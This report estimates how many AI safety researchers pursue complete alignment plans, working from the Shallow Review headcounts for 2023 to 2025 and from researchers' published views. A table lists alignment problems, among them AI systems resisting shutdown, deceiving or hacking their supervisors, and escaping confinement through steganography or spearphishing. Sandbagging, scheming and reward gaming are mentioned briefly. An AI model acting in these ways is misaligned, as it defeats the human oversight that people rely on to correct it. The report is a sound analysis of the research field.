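A range conveys uncertainty better than "11?" but makes change harder to measure. Cognitive emulation could have lost anywhere from one to ten researchers between 2023 and 2024. Guaranteed-safe AI clearly had more people working on it in 2024 than its two predecessors had in 2023, but some of that growth may come from a wider definition, since the new entry also includes related work by Yoshua Bengio and others.

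The merger also combined plans with different goals. The entry describes guaranteed-safe AI as work by several teams with "some big differences" between them. Its summary still involves finding out what futures people prefer, but in a footnote the researcher Nora Ammann describes a more modest version, in which people specify only which states of the world are unsafe. Someone who thinks an end-to-end agenda must give an AI the right values would count the first version and might leave out the second.

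*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls an agenda "an odd unit" because one agenda can be larger than a team and one researcher can contribute to several. Counting by agenda also tends to leave out research without some kind of manifesto, so it can miss early theoretical work that might later become a complete plan.

The largest entry is iterative alignment, in which companies' post-training teams improve a model's behaviour by repeatedly training on its outputs. The reviewers acknowledge that this isn't really an agenda. The 2023 review called it "prosaic alignment", but the reviewers later decided that the people a label covers should be able to accept it. They also supplied the theory of change themselves, because they had seen nobody in these teams state it. They put the staff at about 1,000 in 2023, at least 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. Companies' post-training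 work almost certainly didn't shrink by half between 2024 and 2025, so the change most likely reflects a different guess or a narrower idea of who counts.

Readers corrected the reviews much as they had McAleese's tallies. The 2023 review had an entry for Byrnes. The first version of the 2024 review omitted it, and it was restored after he pointed this out. Omitting one person barely changes the estimate for interpretability, which is 100 or more, but it can remove an entire agenda if only that person works on it. In 2023 a reader involved in research on causal models of agents put its staff at "4–8 full-timers", depending on how one counts PhD students' part-time work.

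Another reader questioned the 2024 entry for OpenAI's automated alignment research, which listed an estimated 10–50 FTEs. The Superalignment team had dissolved that year, and the reader had seen no new work from OpenAI towards an AI alignment researcher. A reviewer replied that people elsewhere in the community were still working on the agenda, and the reader agreed. Both were probably right, so the staff estimate under a company's name may include people who work somewhere else.

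### Thirteen problems and what each agenda could help with

In place of the end-to-end category, the 2024 review has several new labels. One gives the broad type of work, such as engineering or mathematics. Another records how hard the researchers expect alignment to be, from "optimistic" to "worst-case". The most relevant one for complete solutions lists which of Dalrymple's 13 orthodox alignment problems each agenda could help with. In the review's wording, with a short explanation of each, the problems are:

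| | Problem | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value is fragile and hard to specify | Small mistakes in describing human values could be catastrophic |
| 2 | Corrigibility is anti-natural | An AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or changes |
| 3 | Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | An AI that can end the danger from other AIs is powerful enough to be dangerous itself |
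| 4 | Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | Goals that look right in training may turn out wrong in new situations |
| 5 | Instrumental convergence | Power and resources are useful for almost any goal |
| 6 | Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check a plan for ending the danger |
| 7 | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | It could deceive or persuade the people who oversee it |
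| 8 | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | It could exploit flaws in programs that oversee it |
| 9 | Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | AIs might make deals by verifying one another's goals, which people can't do as equals |
| 10 | Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | Copying human psychology doesn't guarantee good behaviour |
| 11 | Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | A careful developer may lose the race to a careless one |
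| 12 | A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself by steganography, spearphishing | A confined AI could escape through hidden messages or targeted scams |
| 13 | Fair, sane pivotal processes | Whoever ends the danger should do it legitimately and wisely |

Problem 6 does not appear in any entry of the 2024 review. Problems 3, 11 and 13 appear in only a few, with large uncertainty, because the reviewers considered them mostly outside the scope of technical work. The labels cover the other nine problems properly.

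The reviewers listed five problems under guaranteed-safe AI, which makes sense for an agenda that grew out of two end-to-end plans. But they also listed five under activation engineering, in which researchers change the numbers inside a running model to steer what it writes. Both lists include problems 1, 4, 7 and 9, with problem 12 added for guaranteed-safe AI and problem 5 for activation engineering.

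Nobody presents activation engineering as a complete route to safe AI. According to its entry, it might "slightly encourage the model to be nice" and add to a set of partial methods. The learning-theoretic agenda, QACI and ARC's theory work have two problems each, although all three are much more ambitious.

The labels produce this result because they record only whether an agenda could help with a problem, not how much. An agenda's coverage is the number of problems it would reduce if it succeeded, so an agenda that removes 5% of each of five problems has the same coverage as one that solves all five. A complete solution has to remove almost entirely every problem that stands in its way, and all its parts have to work together in one system.

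The labels are also the reviewers' best guesses, and the researchers sometimes disagree with them. Alex Altair, who leads a small project to formalise concepts such as agency, objected to having problem 9 on the project's list. Altair aimed to help people understand the problems, not to solve most of them directly, and the reviewers replaced the list with a description along those lines. One entry under miscellaneous work has no list either. It covers a plan to automatically extract what a network has learned and rebuild it as software that people can formally verify. The reviewers wrote that it could help with "most" of the problems by avoiding opaque AI altogether. The plan is arguably a complete route to safe AI, but a reader looking for one under theory would miss it.

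The labels also changed a good deal from one year to the next. In Arb Research's 2025 review, activation engineering drops from five problems to one, the difficulty of specifying values. Guaranteed-safe AI keeps its five, and the learning-theoretic agenda goes from two to three. At least three other agendas, all concerned with fitting AI into human practices, institutions or social rules, also have five. Activation engineering can hardly have lost that much relevance in a year, so the drop reflects how the reviewers applied the labels more than a change in the agenda itself.

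The list does help show which problems get little attention. The 2025 edition's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counts 24 agendas that could help with specifying values and only six that could help with resistance to shutdown.

### The 2025 review

For the third review, Arb Research spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas, or 140 hours in all, not counting time spent collecting material. The final review has about 800 links. The team searched arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and gathered papers by about 120 safety researchers. They also went through Alignment Forum posts, AI posts on the related forum LessWrong, newsletters and a year of Twitter.

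This produced more than 3,000 candidate links. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the team had a language model discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to agendas. The model systematically left out some relevant work, so people then reviewed and reclassified the links it had kept. The team also tried to have AI redraw the list of agendas to fit the papers, but was unhappy with the results. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

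Some mistakes still got through. A reader from AE Studio, a company with an alignment team, reported that three of the titles listed for its work didn't exist, although the links led to real work under other names. A critique in the same entry had an invented title and a placeholder for a link. The reader suspected a language model was responsible. These errors suggest that some entries received little checking. They don't show that the staff estimates are wrong, but a wrong estimate is much harder to notice than a broken link.

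Arb Research began grouping the work less by "charisma", meaning the pull of well-known researchers, and more by type of solution. This was the biggest change for end-to-end agendas, and it probably makes complete plans harder to find, because they often belong to one person and draw on several types of solution.

The group closest to the old end-to-end category is called "safety by construction". It contains guaranteed-safe AI, Byrnes's research on the brain (1–5 FTEs) and Bengio's Scientist AI (1–10 FTEs). Bengio proposes an AI that models the world and is honest about its uncertainty but has no goals of its own. People could use it for science without the risks of an AI that acts independently. It could also check the actions that other AIs propose, and might eventually help people build independent AIs more safely.

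The theory entries include a few more candidates. Agent foundations ultimately aims for AI designs that stay safe even when they reflect on and revise themselves, but Arb Research gives no staff estimate for this agenda. ARC is listed with 1–10 FTEs and a near-term target of making predictions about a network's behaviour that are provably at least as accurate as running the network on many sample inputs.

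A team at the UK AI Security Institute is working on "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a safety process would work if it had enough human data, training time and network capacity. The team chose this approach because full formal verification may be too hard, but such a proof doesn't necessarily show how much data or training is enough. Arb Research estimates that 5–10 FTEs work on this agenda. McAleese's tally includes this work under evaluations instead of listing it separately, so the agenda review is clearly better here.

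The review does worse at avoiding double counting. Someone who splits the year between two agendas can easily count as a full person in both, because public information rarely shows how people divide their time. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, appears under guaranteed-safe AI, and Bengio's own agenda has a separate entry. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and give the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs. These may be two separate groups of that size, or Arb Research may have counted largely the same group twice.

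## How large the end-to-end share is under different definitions

None of the three shallow reviews adds up its staff estimates or gives an end-to-end share. The sums and percentages below are this report's own calculations from the reviewers' figures. Any mistakes in those figures would affect the results, which also depend on choices the reviewers did not have to make.

For 2023, the five agendas that the reviewers called end-to-end solutions had about 5% of the estimated staff. Other defensible definitions put the share between 0.3% and 13%. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are mostly ranges, which are too wide to show whether the share has grown or shrunk.

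### The sum for 2023

The five end-to-end entries are the learning-theoretic agenda (2 FTEs), the Open Agency Architecture (5), provably safe systems (1), Conjecture's cognitive emulation (11) and QACI (3). They add up to 22 FTEs.

The denominator is the sum of all staff figures in the 2023 review, including the many with question marks beside them. The entry on causal models of agents has a range of 4–8, which is counted here as 6. Iterative alignment is left out for now.

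| Heading in the 2023 review | Entries with a figure | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing models | 8 | 190 |
| Controlling them, without iterative alignment | 7 | 59.5 |
| Getting AI to solve the problem | 3 | 38 |
| Theory, including the five end-to-end entries | 16 | 69 |
| Organisations with many different bets | 5 | 83 |
| Total | 39 | 439.5 |

The share is 22 / 439.5, or 5.0%. Adding the 1,000 or so FTEs in iterative alignment to the denominator lowers it to 22 / 1,439.5, or 1.5%.

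Including or excluding iterative alignment affects the end-to-end share more than any other choice about the denominator. The argument for including it is that post-training teams shape how the models people use behave. But the estimate of 1,000 people is the roughest number in the review, and it covers people whose main job is to make a product more useful.

An optimist might even count these teams as working on end-to-end solutions. The reviewers tried to list the conditions under which iterative alignment would be enough. For example, dangerous capabilities would have to be harder to achieve than alignment, and deceiving people would have to be hard for models without practice. If all the conditions hold, ordinary post-training is already a complete route to safe AI, and the end-to-end share for 2023 is 1,022 / 1,439.5, or 71%.

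That uses the term too broadly, since the reviewers had to supply this plan themselves. But it means a small end-to-end share is worrying only if one thinks current methods will fail.

### Missing entries and double counting

Twelve entries in the 2023 review have a question mark instead of a staff figure, and the entry for ARC's theory team has no figure. Some of these groups are probably large. One entry covers red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), and another covers the reward learning research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The review also has a heading for several of Anthropic's safety teams, with nothing under it.

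The 39 stated FTE figures have a median of 5 and a mean of about 11. If each of the 13 missing figures were 5, the total would rise to 504.5 and the share would fall to 4.4%. If each were equal to the mean, the share would fall to 3.8%.

Both calculations treat ARC as subproblem work. If ARC's theory team of 5 FTEs counts as end-to-end instead, the first share becomes 27 / 504.5, or 5.4%. Reclassifying this one small group raises the share by more than adding all the missing staff lowers it.

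Double counting lowers the share. The review lists activation engineering twice, with 15 FTEs as a way of understanding models and 20 as a way of controlling them. Both entries name Alex Turner and Andy Zou and list mostly the same papers. Removing the smaller entry raises the share to 5.2%.

The review's entries for organisations overlap with its earlier entries for topics. Google DeepMind's alignment team has its own entry, with about 40 FTEs, but the 80 FTEs listed for reverse-engineering networks also include DeepMind staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has its own entry with 14 FTEs and also appears in the entries on evaluations and reverse-engineering. Two smaller groups, Redwood Research and the Alignment of Complex Systems group, each have two entries that list mostly the same names.

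If all of these were pure duplicates, removing 15 for activation engineering, 40 for DeepMind, 14 for Apollo, 4 for Alignment of Complex Systems and 2.5 for Redwood would leave 364 and raise the share to 6.0%. This probably overcorrects, since some of DeepMind's team worked on things no other entry covers.

So these two problems each move the share by little more than one percentage point, in opposite directions. Part-time volunteers matter even less. The review mentions about 50 volunteers at EleutherAI, an open research group, in addition to its 12 FTEs. If each worked a fifth of full-time hours, they would add 10 FTEs and lower the share by 0.1 percentage points.

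The denominator could instead come from a tally of organisations. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post arguing that the field is far too small for its task, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers and finds it plausible. Dividing the 22 by 300 gives a share of 7.3%. However, different people made the two counts using different rules, so some of the 22 may not be among the 300.

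The numerator is less certain than these figures suggest. Only the learning-theoretic agenda's estimate, 2 FTEs, has no question mark. If each of the other four guesses could be off by a factor of two, the five agendas had between 12 and 42 FTEs in total, and their share was between 2.8% and 9.1%.

### Narrower and wider definitions

Conjecture accounts for 11 of the 22 FTEs, and its inclusion is the easiest to dispute. Its plan ends with a limited tool and relies on governments to ban anything more dangerous. Someone who thinks a complete plan has to explain how to make highly capable AI safe could count those 11 FTEs as subproblem work. That would halve the end-to-end share to 2.5%, or to 0.8% if the denominator includes iterative alignment.

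The share is smaller still if it includes only methods meant to work however capable the AI becomes. This definition excludes Safeguarded AI, which grew out of the Open Agency Architecture and is designed for bounded tasks, and provably safe systems, which closely resemble it. Only the learning-theoretic agenda and QACI remain, with 5 FTEs and 1.1% of the total. ARC's theory work would also qualify, but there is no figure for it.

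The largest group that a broader definition could add is OpenAI's Superalignment team, with an estimated 30 FTEs. Adding it to the five entries raises the end-to-end total to 52 FTEs and the share to 11.8%.

Superalignment counts as end-to-end if a plan to delegate a problem counts as a plan to solve it. It was meant to produce an automated researcher that would work out the remaining steps, so a critic can reasonably say that it leaves out the hard part. But some of the original five have similar gaps. QACI specifies a goal that an AI with unlimited computing power could pursue, and leaves the design of a real AI for later. If QACI counts as a complete route, it is hard to find a principle that excludes Superalignment.

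Three smaller entries have similar ambitions: Byrnes's work on human social instincts (1 FTE), mild optimisation (2) and Wentworth's research on natural abstractions (2), the idea that different minds may come to divide the world into the same concepts. Including them gives 57 FTEs, or 13.0%. Imitation learning, which trains AI to copy people, is also a candidate because its entry describes it as a "moonshot at safe AGI", but it has no staff figure.

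The widest definition would include companies' overall safety strategies. The 2023 review describes DeepMind's strategy as developing alignment tools, using them to correct mistakes in training, and checking that they keep working as models improve. Counting all 40 people on DeepMind's team would raise the end-to-end count to 97 and the share to 22%. But most of them worked on particular topics, such as interpretability, and under this definition work on any subproblem would count as end-to-end if the company's plan mentioned it. The calculations below therefore exclude company strategies.

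### Shares from ranges

In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the direct successors of the five entries are guaranteed-safe AI (10–50 FTEs), the learning-theoretic agenda (3), QACI (1–10) and Conjecture (1–10). They total 15–73 FTEs. All the stated figures, again excluding iterative alignment, total about 548–1,347 FTEs. Entries such as "100+" are counted as 100, so the true upper end is higher.

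Dividing the low end by the low end and the high end by the high end gives 2.7% and 5.4%. That looks fairly precise, but it assumes that if the reviewers underestimated end-to-end work, they also underestimated everything else. There is no reason why they should have. If n is the end-to-end staff and o is everyone else, the limits are:

lowest share = n_low / (n_low + o_high)

highest share = n_high / (n_high + o_low)

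For 2024, o ranges from 532.5 to 1,273.5. The lowest end-to-end share is 15 / (15 + 1,273.5), or 1.2%, and the highest is 73 / (73 + 532.5), or 12.1%.

The 2025 numerator is 15–118, the sum of guaranteed-safe AI (10–100), Scientist AI (1–10), Byrnes's brain-like AGI safety (1–5) and the learning-theoretic agenda (3). The denominator is 1,142–2,872. The numerator includes Byrnes's work because Arb Research put it in the "safety by construction" group, although the 2023 review did not class it as end-to-end. Leaving it out would lower the highest share by less than half a percentage point.

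The wide definition for 2024 adds five entries:

- automated alignment research, the successor to Superalignment (10–50)
- Byrnes (1)
- natural abstractions (1–10)
- ARC's theory team (1–10)
- the plan to rebuild networks as software that people can formally verify (10)

For 2025 it adds a different five:

- mild optimisation (10–50)
- ARC's research on predicting a network's behaviour (1–10)
- natural abstractions (1–10)
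- asymptotic guarantees (5–10)
- human inductive biases (4), which looks for a theory of learning that covers both people and AI

The last column of the results table adds iterative alignment to the denominator, counted as 1,000 FTEs in 2023 and 2024 and 500 in 2025.

| Year | Definition | End-to-end FTEs | All stated FTEs | Share | Share with iterative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meant to scale indefinitely | 5 | 440 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
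| 2023 | The five entries without Conjecture | 11 | 440 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 2023 | The five end-to-end entries | 22 | 440 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | Wide | 57 | 440 | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | Meant to scale indefinitely | 5–23 | 548–1,347 | 0.4–4.1% | 0.2–1.5% |
| 2024 | Successors without Conjecture | 14–63 | 548–1,347 | 1.1–10.6% | 0.6–3.9% |
| 2024 | Successors of the five entries | 15–73 | 548–1,347 | 1.2–12.1% | 0.7–4.5% |
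| 2024 | Wide | 38–154 | 548–1,347 | 3.1–23.2% | 1.7–9.3% |
| 2025 | Meant to scale indefinitely | 4–13 | 1,142–2,872 | 0.1–1.1% | 0.1–0.8% |
| 2025 | Safety by construction and the learning-theoretic agenda | 15–118 | 1,142–2,872 | 0.5–9.5% | 0.5–6.8% |
| 2025 | Wide | 36–202 | 1,142–2,872 | 1.3–15.4% | 1.1–11.2% |
| 2025 | Could help with five or more of the 13 problems | 25–125 | 1,142–2,872 | 0.9–10.1% | 0.8–7.2% |
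| 2025 | Could help with three or more of the 13 problems | 243–773 | 1,142–2,872 | 10.4–46.2% | 8.6–35.6% |

There is no separate 2025 row excluding Conjecture because it has no staff estimate for that year. The rows for methods meant to scale indefinitely include ARC in 2024 and 2025, when the reviewers estimated its theory work at 1–10 FTEs.

The wide figures for 2025 probably leave out many people. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, and gave no staff estimate for its entry on using existing models to align later ones. If that work had the same 10–50 FTEs that automated alignment research had in 2024, the highest wide share would rise from 15.4% to 18.6%.

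A research category can grow without more of its researchers seeking a complete solution to alignment. Mild optimisation, for example, was listed with 2 FTEs in 2023, a question mark in 2024 and 10–50 FTEs in 2025. Its 2025 outputs include MONA, a Google DeepMind training method meant to stop models from gaming their reward over several steps. The entry still describes mild optimisation as a possible way to build fully aligned AI, but someone can work on MONA without hoping to achieve that.

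### Counting by the 13 problems

The last two rows of the table use the reviewers' labels for which of Dalrymple's 13 problems each agenda could help with, instead of judgments of ambition. The end-to-end share then depends heavily on how many problems an agenda needs to count.

No entry in the 2025 review lists more than five problems. The four that list five (guaranteed-safe AI and the three agendas on human practices and institutions) together have 25–125 FTEs, close to the 15–118 from the test of ambition. The totals are similar mostly because guaranteed-safe AI, the only agenda counted in both, dominates each.

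Lowering the threshold to three problems adds 13 entries that have staff estimates. The learning-theoretic agenda and Scientist AI now qualify, but so do unlearning, monitoring models' written reasoning, and sparse coding, which breaks a network's activations into simpler components that people may be able to interpret. The share rises to between 10% and 46%.

A threshold of three is too low, because it implies that nearly half of the field is working on complete solutions, which nobody thinks is true. A threshold of five excludes the learning-theoretic agenda, which is among the clearest examples of an end-to-end plan. Perhaps no threshold works, because the labels don't record how much an agenda would help.

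### Why the ranges can't show a trend

The main estimates for the three years are 5.0%, 1.2–12.1% and 0.5–9.5%. These ranges are too wide to show a trend. The number of end-to-end staff could have fallen from 73 to 15 between 2024 and 2025, or risen almost eightfold from 15 to 118.

The share reaches these extremes only if every guess is wrong in the direction that pushes it there. If the errors are instead independent, and each range is treated as a margin of error around its midpoint, errors in the many subproblem entries largely cancel, so the denominator can be held at its midpoint. The end-to-end share is then about 2.4–6.9% for 2024 and 1.1–5.6% for 2025. These ranges are narrower but still overlap a great deal.

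Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from guaranteed-safe AI, which accounts for 90 of the 103 FTEs between the low and high ends of the 2025 numerator. If we knew that exactly 30 FTEs worked on it, the 2025 total would be 35–48 FTEs and the share would be 1.3–4.1%, even if every other estimate kept its full range.

The end-to-end share also depends on how much of guaranteed-safe AI is counted. Arb Research defines guaranteed-safe AI as getting AI to produce outputs, such as code or control systems, with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification. This definition is broad enough to include useful software engineering that isn't part of a plan for superintelligence. The five outputs listed for 2025 include a benchmark for writing formally verified programs and a set of tools for specifying and checking code. If only half the staff in guaranteed-safe AI worked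 towards a complete solution, the 2025 share would be 0.4–5.5%.

A related problem is that the midpoints of the smaller ranges can be too high. The first version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave Altair's project on formalising agency 1–10 FTEs, and Altair corrected this to 2, averaged over the year. The midpoint of the original range is 5.5, nearly three times the corrected figure. This is only one case, but a range of 1–10 probably means a number near the bottom when an agenda has only a couple of known researchers, such as QACI, whose entry that year names two people.

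Using midpoints for 2024 and 2025 makes the end-to-end share appear to fall steadily, from 5.0% in 2023 to 4.6% in 2024 (44 of 947 FTEs) and 3.3% in 2025 (66.5 of 2,007), even though the number of end-to-end researchers triples.

The share falls only because the estimated total number of staff more than doubles between 2024 and 2025. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, so most of the increase must come from how the team divided up the field, wider coverage or higher guesses. The 2024 review listed 110–150 FTEs across two staffed entries for evaluations and red-teaming, while the 2025 review listed 361–690 across twelve. The 2024 review had listed some of these staff under organisations such as Apollo, but the 2025 review could also count a researcher who tests models for deception again under scheming, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and situational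 awareness.

If the 2024 midpoint had grown by 20%, it would have reached about 1,136 in 2025. The same 66.5 end-to-end FTEs would then be 5.9% of the field, and the share would seem to have risen.

Using McAleese's 2025 tally of about 600 FTEs as the denominator avoids this kind of double counting, but the numerator is as uncertain as before, so the end-to-end share ranges from 2.5% to 20%.

Including iterative alignment in the denominator creates another false trend. The highest possible share rises from 4.5% in 2024 to 6.8% in 2025, partly because the reviewers roughly halved their estimate for iterative alignment teams.

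## What researchers themselves say about how few work on the whole problem

Several researchers have said whether they think enough people are working on the whole problem, without adding up staff estimates. They often know things that a review of public information would miss, such as what colleagues at companies spend their time on. But they disagree about what the whole problem is, which greatly affects their answers.

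### The June 2026 post

On 12 June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA*, a short post whose full title was then "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment". Both work in AI safety, but neither works on alignment. By alignment they meant making sure that superintelligent AIs have human values or follow human instructions. They listed everyone they knew of who was working on that:

- ARC, which is pursuing a research bet by Paul Christiano
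- "probably" Sequent, an organisation that had gone public the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, namely its agent foundations work and some of its work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge
- scattered people at universities or working independently, some of them around Berkeley

The list ends with a pair of question marks, and there is no headcount.

Nguyen and Barnett classed most other safety work as indirect, including evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy, demonstrations and the general science of AI. They thought research on how misalignment arises should perhaps count in part. They also said many people are trying to align the next generation of models well enough for those models to help align their successors, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned.

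They later changed the title to "PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment" and called the original "unnecessarily provocative". In an added note, they say that much of the field's other work, and possibly all of it, is ultimately meant to bring about aligned superintelligence less directly. They left the list unchanged but were not very confident about where to draw the line. They now claim that not much work "unarguably directly" tries to find out how to align superintelligence.

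The word "unarguably" makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. If work counts only when nobody disputes it, the total falls every time someone proposes a stricter definition. Even ARC could be excluded. One reader pointed out that ARC's methods are meant to make a model behave as specified, whatever it might secretly want. A model that wanted to turn the world into paperclips but would never do so would meet that goal. It would satisfy the half of Nguyen and Barnett's definition about following instructions, but arguably not the half about human values.

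Commenters on *PSA* also suggested adding AE Studio, the company Softmax, Owain Evans's research group, and teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One asked why MIRI was missing, and quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI saying it still had "a very small alignment research team". Bensinger had added that MIRI now mainly tries to make sure there is enough time to solve the problem.

### "A few hundred people"

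The longest reply appears to be by Christiano, since another commenter attributes its argument to him. He estimates that "a few hundred people" do research he would call direct alignment work. He says this is fewer than people might think, but far more than almost nobody.

If "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, that is between a third and two thirds of the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 tally. Christiano is probably including company staff whom McAleese didn't count, which would make the true share lower. Still, his estimate and the post's could differ this much even if they were based on the same view of what every researcher in the field does.

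Christiano's count includes scalable oversight, interpretability, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and research on how traits such as honesty carry over from training to new situations. He expects many of the lessons from this work to remain important as AI becomes more powerful.

He agrees that the field has invested much more in incremental improvements than in indefinitely scalable methods. One reason is growing interest in aligning slightly superhuman systems first and then "building the plane as we fly it". He thinks excluding this work because it might not scale forever would stretch the definition of alignment.

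The field has also put more effort into detecting misalignment than into building aligned systems. Christiano accepts that these are different activities, but if asked for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest developing "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem. Better measurement could be most of what the field needs.

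He concedes that there is "a real chance" that incremental methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, or that they will never work very well. He believes that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) all underrate scalable and foundational work. He also considers ARC's research some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties.

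Christiano has a stake in this because his own research is at the top of the list, and ARC would benefit if people believed that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. His argument that the list is too short is more credible because it goes against that interest, but the same interest is a reason to discount his view that work like ARC's is underrated.

### Where the line falls

Several readers thought Nguyen and Barnett had drawn the line inconsistently. One couldn't see why ARC's "ambitious, speculative version" of interpretability counted when work building on today's interpretability methods did not. Any contact with the most advanced current models seemed to this reader to disqualify a researcher. The reader argued that people who make released models more honest learn a lot about supervising stronger ones, although they often don't publish what they learn.

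Another reader objected to including debate while leaving out other work on current methods. This reader argued that debate does not scale indefinitely and only produces a training signal, and that getting from that signal to an aligned AI requires either dubious assumptions or another technique.

Someone else tentatively suggested a rule behind the list. Their reasoning was that methods that work on current systems may tell us little about superintelligent ones, and that people who want to fix current systems will gravitate towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those offer the easiest gains. This is a reasonable defence of the post, and it explains why ARC is on the list. But it makes the count depend on a forecast of which methods will eventually fail, which is what the two sides disagree about.

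A more useful comment distinguished between finding techniques that work for AI of any capability and finding techniques that work for the earliest superintelligent systems, two goals the post had conflated. The second might be much easier, and it could be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors.

Nguyen and Barnett's list falls between two definitions of a complete solution. Counting only indefinitely scalable methods would remove debate and leave ARC and some theorists. Counting methods for the first superintelligent systems would keep debate but add most scalable oversight and the attempts to automate alignment research. Readers who hold either definition could therefore object to parts of the list.

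One reader suggested the term "meta-alignment" for research that is supposed to help with alignment but isn't part of any plan for achieving it. This is close to the idea of subproblem work. The reader's examples were Google DeepMind's interpretability work and much of the research at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Evans's group. The reader thought the field had quietly moved from alignment to meta-alignment and worried that researchers were choosing problems because they were easy to study, but acknowledged reasonable arguments that such work could eventually lead to real alignment.

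### Earlier versions of the complaint

For years before the 2026 post, people had been saying that almost nobody works on the real problem. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that "almost nobody" was focusing on the most central technical challenges. In July 2022 he reviewed the field's plans one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

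The "hard bit" is what Soares calls the sharp left turn. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise to many new areas, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. The analogy is to evolution, which selected humans for having children, but humans invented birth control once they became clever enough. Soares asked whether each plan would keep an AI pursuing a chosen goal through such a change.

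| Plan, and a person or group linked to it | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Assumes that we can already make an AI keep a goal of our choice |
| Train a second system to report what the first one knows (ARC) | The second system may stop understanding the first just when its abilities jump |
| Use many narrow AI services instead of one general AI (Eric Drexler) | Tries to get around the problem |
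| Interpretability (Neel Nanda) | Worth having, but researchers are aiming too low for it to solve the problem |
| Teach AI to extend human concepts to new situations (Stuart Armstrong) | Has no clear connection to the hard bit so far |
| Political agreement between developers (Andrew Critch) | Would relieve some pressure, but isn't a technical solution |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | Attacks the problem, but probably won't succeed |
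| Mathematical theory (Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant) | Attacks the problem, but could take a century at the current rate |

Soares wrote most of these verdicts as replies to imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that the real people would probably not endorse them. Even the imaginary Wentworth says he has mostly moved on to something else.

Soares says in the audit that fifty people trying theory like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's might find a way in, compared with the "3–6" trying it then. That figure counts only people doing that kind of theory, not everyone working on the hard bit.

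Soares was pleasantly surprised by how many of the listed plans had some bearing on the hard problem, but most of the field, weighted by person-hours, was still doing something else. The agenda reviews show the same difference between the number of plans and the amount of work on them, since one researcher's complete plan gets an entry just as a technique with a hundred researchers does. Soares predicted "death by problem not assailed", meaning that humanity would fail for lack of trying, even though the problem might be only normally hard.

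Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in 2023 in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which compares 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The 100,000 was a guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who attended one conference in 2021. Aschenbrenner also reported that about 7 of the roughly 400 people at OpenAI were on its scalable alignment team.

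A later estimate gives nearly the same ratio. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts the number of safety researchers in 2025 at 1,250 and estimates that there is at most one for every 300 AI researchers and engineers, which implies at least 375,000 researchers and engineers. The ratio barely changed because both numbers grew about fourfold, the larger one partly because it now includes engineers. The ratio compares AI safety with the whole AI field, so it doesn't show how few safety researchers work on complete solutions.

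Aschenbrenner found the research itself more striking evidence. Very little of it seemed to both address the core difficulties and offer a plan that might work within five years. He thought alignment was solvable and wanted an effort on the scale of the moon landing.

Soares, Aschenbrenner, and Nguyen and Barnett all say that few people are working on the core of the problem, but they would count different people. ARC comes first on the 2026 list, but Soares thought its 2022 plan missed the point, and Aschenbrenner was very sceptical of the more mathematical approach it took up afterwards. Soares had the most hope for abstract theory, which Aschenbrenner considered too far removed from real AI systems. Aschenbrenner thought the most plausible existing plan was to improve human supervision step by step with help from AI, although he thought it should only be a backup. Soares said that training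 an AI on an objective and hoping that some cleverness makes it work was like walking into razor blades.

So researchers' agreement that almost nobody works on the core problem is weaker evidence than it looks. If a field had ten equal camps, each convinced that only its own approach addressed the core problem, everyone could sincerely say that 90% of the field was missing the point. This would be evidence that they disagree about the problem, but would tell us little about how many people are trying to solve it.

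### What the surveys found

Surveys reach more people than forum posts do, though not always the most relevant people. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio's longer version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also covers about 250 effective altruists.

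AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It gave $40 to charity for each alignment researcher who had a current grant. It lists donations for 93 people, which suggests about a quarter of the sample didn't qualify or didn't choose a charity. Most of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Some respondents didn't name an employer. Those who did named OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others, but not Google DeepMind, ARC or MIRI.

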